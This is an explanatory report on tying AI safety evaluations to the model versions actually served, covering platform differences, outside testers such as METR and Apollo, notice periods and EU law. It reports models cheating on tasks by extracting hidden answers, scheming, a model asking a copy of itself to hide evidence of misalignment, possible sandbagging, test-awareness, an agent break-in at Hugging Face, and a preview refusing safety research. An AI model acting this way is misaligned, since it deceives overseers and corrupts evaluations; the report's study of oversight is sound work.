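Some of the evidence in the card comes from a different model. To argue that Opus 4.7 can't replace human researchers, Anthropic described mistakes made by Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had used for longer. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic held no expert sessions on biological or chemical weapons. It relied on automated tests and on its earlier finding that Mythos Preview, which it considered stronger overall, had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

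This saves months of work, but it is sound only if Mythos Preview is at least as capable in the areas that matter. On one test, Opus 4.8 designed DNA fragments that got past the screening used by gene-synthesis companies for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview scored zero. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to its grading script, which it believes wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. Even with a perfect chain of custody linking the served Opus 4.8 to its safety report, an auditor would still have to judge whether this argument holds.

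### One model name on different platforms

Many customers access a model through a cloud company rather than its developer, and the developer's safety report may not describe what they get. Abraham and Bucknall give examples of three kinds of difference.

A developer and a cloud host can retire the same model months apart. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock gave 10 September as the model's end date. Cohere withdrew an early version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock's end date was eleven months later. Researchers can therefore repeat an old study on Bedrock after the developer has withdrawn the model. But a developer's retirement notice doesn't show that people have stopped using the model, which matters if the developer withdrew it because of a fault.

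Platforms also differ in their safety filters. Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API doesn't have these filters. Suppose a model refuses 60% of a set of harmful requests, and a filter blocks half of the rest. A tester would find 80% of the requests refused or blocked with the filter, and 60% refused without it. Both figures are correct, but a report that names only the model doesn't explain the difference. The filter may also block harmless requests, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better service.

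The third difference is numerical precision. Groq doesn't disclose the format in which it serves gpt-oss-120b, so customers can't find out whether precision explains any difference between its answers and Together AI's.

The same problem arises between a company's chat product and its API. Of the seven developers with both, only Mistral includes changes to its chat product in its API changelog. A regulator who sees ChatGPT give dangerous advice can't infer from public documents that an application built on OpenAI's API would do the same.

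### How much weight the scores can bear

A company's total score is a poor guide to how well it documents its safety testing. The table shows the total scores beside the results for the seven questions about safety evaluations.

| Developer | Total points | Share of applicable maximum | Safety-evaluation points (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% | 4 |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% | 3 |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% | 5 |
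| Google | 18 | 48.6% | 4 |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% | 4 |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% | 0 |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% | 2 |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% | 4 |

Mistral and DeepSeek got no points for safety evaluations but finished well ahead of Meta, which got four. This is partly because three questions about notice periods and how long models stay available are worth up to nine points, more than all seven questions about safety evaluations together. Meta's total may also be low because its API was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study, so the rater couldn't inspect everything.

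The paper's text calls Cohere the highest-scoring provider, but its table gives OpenAI more points. Cohere has the higher percentage because two questions didn't apply to it. Cohere lost only one point for terms that forbid customers to benchmark its models. The hosts' scores differ even less. Six of the seven got three points out of four, so Together AI tied with Groq even though Groq doesn't disclose its precision.

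Relying on one rater makes borderline scores uncertain. Abraham and Bucknall say Anthropic only partly meets the requirement to name the tested version, because of the results taken from several snapshots. But the question allows only zero or one, and they scored it one. A stricter rater could have given zero, and then no developer would have met the requirement. The second author's check makes factual mistakes less likely, but it doesn't show how often two independent raters would disagree. The finding that no developer offers proof of identity is much safer, since a single public counterexample would refute it and both authors looked for one.

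A larger limitation is that the scorecard measures what companies disclose, not how much their models change. A company that never changed a model after launch would get the same score as one that altered its filters every week, if both published the same documents. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and warn that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

They argue that served models change in practice, but their examples don't directly concern fixed snapshots. DeepSeek's and Google's aliases are supposed to move to new versions, and Groq documents that it sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. None of this shows that OpenAI changed gpt-5-2025-08-07 after testing it. The better evidence on fixed names is mixed. Facchini's repeated audit of GPT-4.1 suggests a change, but monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues found none at OpenAI.

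### If the model stayed the same

If OpenAI tested exactly the model that it serves as gpt-5-2025-08-07 and has changed nothing since, the results in its system card are as accurate as they would be if outsiders could verify this. Being unable to verify it affects only how confident outsiders can be that the results apply to the served model.

The value of that confidence depends on how bad an undetected change could be. Imagine a report in which a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of jailbreak attempts. An outsider thinks there is a 95% chance that the served system matches the tested one, and fears a rate of 20% if it doesn't. The outsider's best estimate is

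$$0.95\times 1\% + 0.05\times 20\% = 1.95\%$$

A small chance that the model changed has nearly doubled the estimate. If the worst plausible rate after a change were 2%, the estimate would be 1.05%, and the lack of a verified link between the report and the served model would hardly matter. A chain of custody is therefore most useful for safeguards whose failure would be both severe and hard to notice, and least useful for qualities that thousands of users check every day.

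Changes to the served system also affect some results more than others. A refusal rate measured with safeguards on can go out of date as soon as the company adjusts a classifier, as Anthropic did twice with Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.7's score of 0.82 on the virus test is harder to tie to the served model, but a looser filter wouldn't make it wrong, because Anthropic was trying to measure what the model could do without safeguards. Further training of the weights could make that estimate wrong.

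Outsiders can regain some of the lost confidence by repeating the published tests. If their refusal rates match the company's within the margin of error, the model's behavior on that kind of request probably hasn't changed much. Abraham and Bucknall's requirements for a complete chain include enough detail to repeat the tests and a named version that customers can still request. Repeating the tests works for ordinary harmful requests but works badly for weapons tests, because publishing the questions could be dangerous and outsiders can't get the helpful-only versions of the model.

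The lack of a public link between safety reports and the served model causes the most trouble after an accident. If a hosted model helps someone cause serious harm, investigators will want to know whether the safety tests missed the danger or a later change introduced it. The company may have internal records that would show which, but the scorecard doesn't measure those. Public information alone wouldn't allow investigators to refute a company that wrongly blamed a later change, or allow a company to prove that its model had stayed the same.

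## Outside safety testers and the version they were given

A few outside organisations can examine a model before its developer releases it. One of the most active is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Testers like METR see much more than an ordinary API customer. But the version they test is sometimes not the one the company releases, so readers have to work out how much of the result applies to the released model.

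Testing may begin before training ends, so a tester may receive several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different times). The developer may also switch off filters, supply a helpful-only version, or show the tester the model's full reasoning. In return, testers usually accept a short deadline and limits on what they publish. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with visible reasoning, for ten business days. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does use access and tokens that the companies provide.

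### Levels of access

With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, or train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) also describes outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. A tester can have the documents without the weights, as METR often does.

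Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A tester who can only query a model looks for failures largely by trial and error. This can prove that a failure exists, but finding none is poor evidence that the model has none. A tester with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, and can fine-tune the model to find out whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability.

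*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about a specific system. It also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is true only if the auditor queries the system that people use. In April 2026, an auditor with API access to Claude Opus 4.6 would have tested a better system than the one most Claude Code users had.

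*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels based on how much confidence an audit should give. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A single audit covers only the versions that existed while it was under way, so following a model through later changes to its weights and filters requires continuous checking.

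Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic went further and started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

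### What METR received from OpenAI

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

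Readers of the evaluation could not easily tell which GPT-5 METR had tested, because OpenAI lists several models under that name, including gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano. Lucas Sato of METR, replying to a comment on the forum LessWrong, confirmed that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have said so. Readers still can't tie that name to a dated snapshot. Sato also listed what METR had redacted, including the exact wording of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions.

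For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR published a dated log of its access.

| November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets visible reasoning for that checkpoint and sends OpenAI its questions |
| 7 | METR gets a second checkpoint, also with visible reasoning |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
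| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat the tests |
| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR had two days between the warning and the preliminary report. METR collected every result after the warning unless the report identifies it as coming from an early checkpoint. The report doesn't explain the bug, so readers can't tell whether the fault was in the weights or in the software that served them. The log is still unusually informative, because without it readers would assume that METR had spent two weeks testing one working model.

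METR also published a summary of OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. If the first were false, a low score could reflect the suppression, and OpenAI could restore the ability before release.

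By June 2026 the terms had improved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the model in Codex. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model asked another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch worse behaviour. But if later models seem to misbehave less, training may have either fixed the problem or taught them to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't tell which through ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

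### When a test sets an upper limit

For a dangerous ability, readers want to know the most that the released system could do for anybody. A test of an earlier version can tell them, but only under certain conditions:

- The developer has not made the model more capable since the test, through further training or better tools.
- The tester got close to the model's best performance, without interference from refusals, filters or deliberate underperformance.
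- The tasks were hard enough that a more capable model would have scored higher.

If these conditions hold, the limit stays valid however the company sets its filters.

A wide safety margin makes the exact version even less important. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected that OpenAI's models could reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, assuming fast but plausible progress and allowing for OpenAI having had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days earlier.

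METR judged that even a time horizon of 20 hours would be too short to pose either of the two dangers it was studying: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can keep itself running outside human control. If the released version's horizon had been twice as long as the tested version's, it would have been about five and a half hours, and the conclusion would have been the same.

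That margin has shrunk as models have improved. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not establish a limit from them. It relied instead on the general trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

METR used its own tests to supplement the company's information about Mythos 5.1. That information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. When a model solves nearly every task, a small difference between the tested and released versions could matter, and most of the evidence about that difference comes from the developer.

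The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 has this problem. METR (2026) published its summary on 9 November, but the observations date from 23 September and concern a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. METR considered the snapshot a substantial improvement on Fable 5.1 for tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. The label suggests that a later version followed, and an upper limit on the early version's abilities does not necessarily apply to its successor. METR refers readers to its more recent assessment of Anthropic, which draws on much more internal information.

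### Why testers need the logs

A final score can be badly wrong if nobody reads what the model did to get it. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
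|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 2 hours 42 minutes | About 11 hours |
| Discarded | Not reported | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes | More than 270 hours |

The choice hardly affected the estimate for the older model, but it changed the newer model's estimate more than twentyfold. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. When it discarded the cheating attempts, the range was 13 to 11,400 hours. Someone who had only the test software's pass marks would have arrived at the figure in the last row without knowing about the cheating.

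An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs for possible cheating, and METR's reviewers decided that 14 of them were real cases. The monitor had previously caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models.

Reading a model's reasoning helps testers detect sandbagging, which is when a model fails on purpose to look less capable. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its monitor flagged seven as possible sandbagging, and reviewers judged all seven false alarms. This is fairly weak evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging, because the same monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, and only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from METR's research-engineering tasks, 11 of those from the early checkpoint.

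Visible reasoning is useful only if the model writes down what drives its choices. Training a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning can make that reasoning worthless as evidence, so METR asked OpenAI about this kind of training. After release, outsiders with ordinary API access can't repeat a check of the reasoning because OpenAI hides it.

### Behaviour can change in either direction

Tests of behaviour have no such natural upper limit. Further training can make a model more or less deceptive while hardly changing its capabilities. A single update made GPT-4o sycophantic, even though that update did well in OpenAI's standard tests.

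In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the finding in the Opus 4 system card. It attributed the scheming mainly to the snapshot's excessive obedience to system prompts, since Apollo's tests tended to include instructions to pursue a goal at all costs. Anthropic said it had largely fixed this problem and that the final version schemed much less in similar tests. It did not ask Apollo for a formal assessment of the final version.

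Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a model that follows any system prompt too eagerly would do badly in these tests. But the evidence that the fix worked comes from Anthropic itself. Apollo could have settled the matter by running the same tests on the final version. Without those results, it would be wrong to quote Apollo's warning as a description of the Opus 4 that customers used, or to count Apollo among those who found the released model acceptable.

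Stating the version clearly prevents at least the first mistake. In a case study of whether coding agents sabotage safety research, the UK AI Security Institute identifies one of the four models it tested as Claude Opus 4.5 Preview, a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. It found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four, but the preview often refused to help with safety research. Readers know that these refusals came from the preview and that the released model would need separate testing. Outside testing of behaviour has since become a regular part of some releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment evaluations by the institute and Apollo.

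A short test may miss harmful behavior even when it is run on the right version. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three staged scenarios in which a model can leak secrets, blackmail someone or let a person die. The model never took the harmful action. For each scenario, ten such runs can rule out only harmful-action rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. That many runs would not have revealed a moderate difference between two checkpoints.

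A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found signs, in 43% of the transcripts, that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A tester could therefore have the released weights, served exactly as they are to users, and still see behaviour that users won't. Anthropic's investigators needed tools that read the model's internal workings to measure this awareness, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access.

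### The Llama 4 model that voters preferred

LMArena is a website that ranks models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same prompt. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put the experimental version second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first mistook the ranked model for the released one, then added a correction.

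The ranked model was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and Meta had customised it to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

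Meta said it experiments with many versions and had tuned this one for conversation. It had some grounds for defending itself because, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had submitted the model under an accurate name. But voters couldn't tell from the name that the result would not apply to the model they could download.

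In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena replied that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena updated its leaderboard policies to reinforce its commitment to fair and reproducible evaluations.

People noticed the mismatch within days because Meta had published the weights. Anyone could run the released Maverick and see that its answers lacked the style of those on LMArena. With a closed model, users could still have compared the API's answers with the published votes, but could not have ruled out that the company had changed the served model since the vote.

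### What testers may publish

METR worked on the OpenAI models under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its reports. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

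METR's terms with Anthropic have varied. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

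Later in 2026, METR got much deeper access, but readers could see less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it shows.

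Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, regards this kind of trust as a poor foundation for safety standards. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator can't verify a company's claim against an agreed test. Other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. Anthropic's worry about helping rivals is a legitimate reason to withhold training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold which version an evaluator examined and when.

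METR does give that information in its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because METR ties its conclusion to that date, nobody can fairly apply it to a model Anthropic finished in September.

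Deep access also depends on employees being willing to talk to the tester. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at the company Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not give details.

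The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. Public information doesn't show whether that happened. Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell METR have a reason to tell it less. An evaluator may have no other way to learn that a checkpoint has a bug or that the company has trained it further.

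## Notice periods, contracts and law on model changes

An outside tester who knows which version they examined can still lose access to it within months. The warning they get depends mostly on documents the provider writes and can edit. Facchini collected 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and terms of use of six companies, as they stood on 29 October 2026. For generally available models, the promised notice ranges from none to six months, and no contract guarantees that a model will stay the same. Facchini was the only person to classify the passages, with help from a language model, but published the web address and date of each one so others can check the result.

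### Promised notice and actual notice

| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice for recent models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for previews and experimental models | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months; Gemini 3.7 Flash: none |

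Facchini could compare promised and actual notice for only two models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411. Both were due six months' notice and got three. OpenAI's full list of retirements is more mixed. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1 all got six months, as did GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised variant that was due only three. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 October 2026, and both will close on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no such reason for GPT-4.1. By the end of October, a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice" had appeared on OpenAI's developer forum.

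A company can also change how much notice it promises. In the autumn of 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for every public model except the little-used Claude 1 family. The current page, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days. Anthropic gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025, but only 76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that August. It has given 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement date announced since December 2025. Anthropic may have changed the policy before it announced the Sonnet retirement, in which case it followed the rule then in force. Even so, a customer who chose the model in 2024 and planned around six months' notice would have had less time than expected to replace it.

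Anthropic also publishes a date before which it doesn't expect to retire each model, usually about a year after release. Claude Opus 5.5 should remain available until at least 22 September 2027. These dates give an auditor more time than any of the notice periods, but Anthropic calls them tentative, and they cover only availability. Claude Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks in its first month, and its filters changed under the same name.

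Google's customers have the least certainty. On 18 September 2026, Google said that it had not deprecated its Gemini 2.5 models and would serve them "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements, Google gave that notice on 2 November. From 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October, and on 15 December, nine weeks later, Google will start sending requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon.

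When Anthropic or Mistral retires a model, requests to it fail, so a researcher finds out at once. A redirect like Google's is much easier to miss.

Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* promises at least a month's notice before retiring a model, even an experimental one. But on 29 September 2026, Mistral's changelog listed two smaller models, one for reading documents and one experimental, as retiring the next day. Unless Mistral had warned customers elsewhere, they had one day to switch.

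Chat products retire models on a different schedule from APIs. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before removing o3 and 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5. It removed o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026 but kept it in the API until December, so for more than three months testers could still examine o3, but not in the product where most people had used it.

### Why models retire and what happens to their weights

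Old models take up chips that a provider could use for newer ones. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. An OpenAI email that a forum user posted in *Deprecation notice* gives two other reasons for retiring models, better reliability and a simpler choice of models. These are ordinary business reasons. A rule that forced companies to serve every model forever would delay new models or make them more expensive.

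Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models. According to Facchini, the promise lasts for as long as the company exists. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access "for ongoing and comparative studies" when a model is retired, and it hopes to make past models public again, but gives no date. Until then, the promise mainly helps Anthropic and any authority that can compel it to run an old model. For example, a court investigating an accident could ask for a test of the original weights instead of relying on the company's account. To recreate the system that users had on the day of the accident, Anthropic would also need the filters, system prompt and serving software in use then.

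Some developers may be able to keep using an OpenAI model after its public shutdown by buying dedicated capacity. This could suit a bank that needs time to replace a system, but few academic researchers could afford to rent servers just to repeat an old experiment.

### What customers agree to

The companies give their notice periods in their documentation, not in the contracts that Facchini examined. Google reserves the right to discontinue any API at any time without liability. Mistral promises reasonable notice before it ends a service but doesn't specify a number of days. Anthropic's terms allow termination on 30 days' notice, half the period in its documentation. OpenAI lets customers leave if it materially reduces what the service can do. Customers therefore have some right to leave, but they can't require a company to keep offering the model they tested. Large customers may negotiate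 better terms privately. Together AI's standard contract, for instance, offers no guarantee of stability unless a separate order form includes one.

Promises to keep a named version fixed also have gaps. Anthropic's promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Microsoft goes further for the generally available models in its catalogue, saying that their weights and interfaces are fixed and that security patches to the software around them "don't affect model outputs". The claim about patches would be hard to guarantee if taken literally, since even rounding differences can change an answer. Microsoft presumably means that the patches aren't intended to change answers.

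Some contracts also limit what customers may test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Of the six, only Cohere mentions benchmarking explicitly, forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The host Together AI has a similar ban on "competitive analysis or benchmarking". The other five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, broadly prohibit using their services for competing products. A university that compares Claude with GPT-6 isn't building a competitor, but a company that sells its own model and publishes the same comparison might be.

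The companies have legitimate reasons to restrict how their models are used. Someone who sends a model 100,000 varied questions may be measuring it or collecting answers to train a rival model (distillation), and the traffic looks much the same to the provider. A competitor can also choose a test that makes its own product look good. These reasons justify a ban on distillation better than they justify Cohere's wording, which also covers neutral testers.

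The count of six probably overstates how often contracts stop independent research. The only enforcement Abraham and Bucknall describe was between rivals. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. Anthropic told *WIRED* that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. For safety researchers, bans on harmful prompts may matter more. Such a ban kept Monteuuis and colleagues from trying jailbreaks on Claude.

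### What European law requires when a model changes

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models as well as the products that companies build on them. Article 53 requires developers of these models to keep technical documentation up to date, including their testing methods and results, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

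The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta declined. It contains several commitments that bear on model changes:

- Signatories update the documentation when a model changes, and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release.
- For a model with systemic risk, they update the safety report if they have reason to think that a change has seriously weakened their case for calling the risks acceptable. If they made the change deliberately, they finish the update before releasing it.
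- They send the AI Office a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and each update has a date, a version number and a list of changes.
- They give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

Article 92 also lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and demand access through an API or other means, including source code. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

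Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. OpenAI will have retired GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, by then. GPT-5 gets no grace period because it was released five days after the rules took effect.

These rules could give the AI Office much of the chain of custody that outsiders lack. After an accident, the office could ask a developer which version it had tested and what it had changed since. But most of the records go only to the regulator, and neither the Act nor the Code requires public notice of every change. Facchini also finds no notice period in the Act for companies that build on another company's model. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, would have to monitor the system throughout its life, even though the model's developer decides when the model changes.

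The law also does not settle which changes count. Abraham and Bucknall object that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" rarely come with a measurable threshold. The Commission's guidelines include one based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning. A new system prompt or a looser filter would never reach it, because neither requires training the main model. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. Whether it owed the AI Office an updated report depended on how much the change weakened its safety case, and Anthropic had to make the initial judgement.

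Companies make similar judgements when they label their releases. Mistral's public register calls Mistral Medium 3.0 a base model, 3.1 an update and 3.5 a model version, but classes all three as general-purpose AI models. A rule that applied only to new versions would need to define "new version" so that a company couldn't avoid the rule by calling its next release an update.

### New York's yearly audit

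Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated tools that they use in hiring, and the result remains valid for up to a year. If an employer had obtained an audit on 1 September 2026 for a tool built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the audit would have described the model in use for only 37 of the 365 days, because of Google's redirect on 8 October.

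The rule can also require too much. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own server and never changes it still needs a new audit every year. That audit may be useful anyway, because the applicants may have changed.

A yearly audit deadline is easy to enforce, since an inspector only has to compare two dates. It also eventually catches changes that nobody announced. If Facchini is right that GPT-4.1 behaved differently after a year under the same name, a rule that required a new audit only after an announcement would have missed the change.

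### Three triggers for disclosure or retesting

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers. They give numerical thresholds only as examples and leave regulators to choose the values.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
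| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large set of prompts under the same name | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokeniser | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger would probably have helped users most in the incidents of 2026. A dated entry for the length limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April would have let users compare the date of the change with the date their complaints began. The trigger would also have covered Fable 5's original hidden safeguard if the safeguard changed the prompt, but the trigger's list doesn't mention steering vectors.

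None of the triggers would have revealed the 2025 compiler bug quickly. Anthropic didn't know about the bug, so it had nothing to log, and its evaluations weren't sensitive enough to detect it. A drift test would have caught it only by sending enough requests to the affected servers.

Full disclosure of every component would also produce a lot of paperwork. A large provider may adjust prompts, tools and routing many times a month, and readers could miss an important change to a filter among hundreds of trivial entries. Publishing the details of a filter would help people evade it. A log could avoid both problems by giving only the date, the component and the kind of request affected, with the full record available to a regulator.

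The component trigger lets a company make an urgent repair first and report it afterwards, so it would not have delayed OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt, as a long approval process would have. The capability trigger is more of a problem for urgent repairs, because one that sharply increased refusals could require a full new evaluation even though it made the model safer.

Ordinary noise could set off the capability and drift triggers too. If a regulator had set the threshold at three percentage points and accepted single runs, 22% of Arnob's comparisons of an unchanged model with itself would have triggered a new safety evaluation. Even a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a month, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year ($1-0.95^{12}$). Developers would need to repeat a test before acting on the result, which costs less than an unnecessary evaluation.

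Developers could also tune their models to a fixed set of trigger tests. A company could keep refusals steady on the official questions while its model became easier to misuse in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders hold secret ones, but accept that neither would fully solve the problem. Changing the questions also makes it harder to compare results over time. Keeping one secret set fixed and rotating another would preserve the comparison, as long as the provider couldn't recognise the fixed questions from repeated use.

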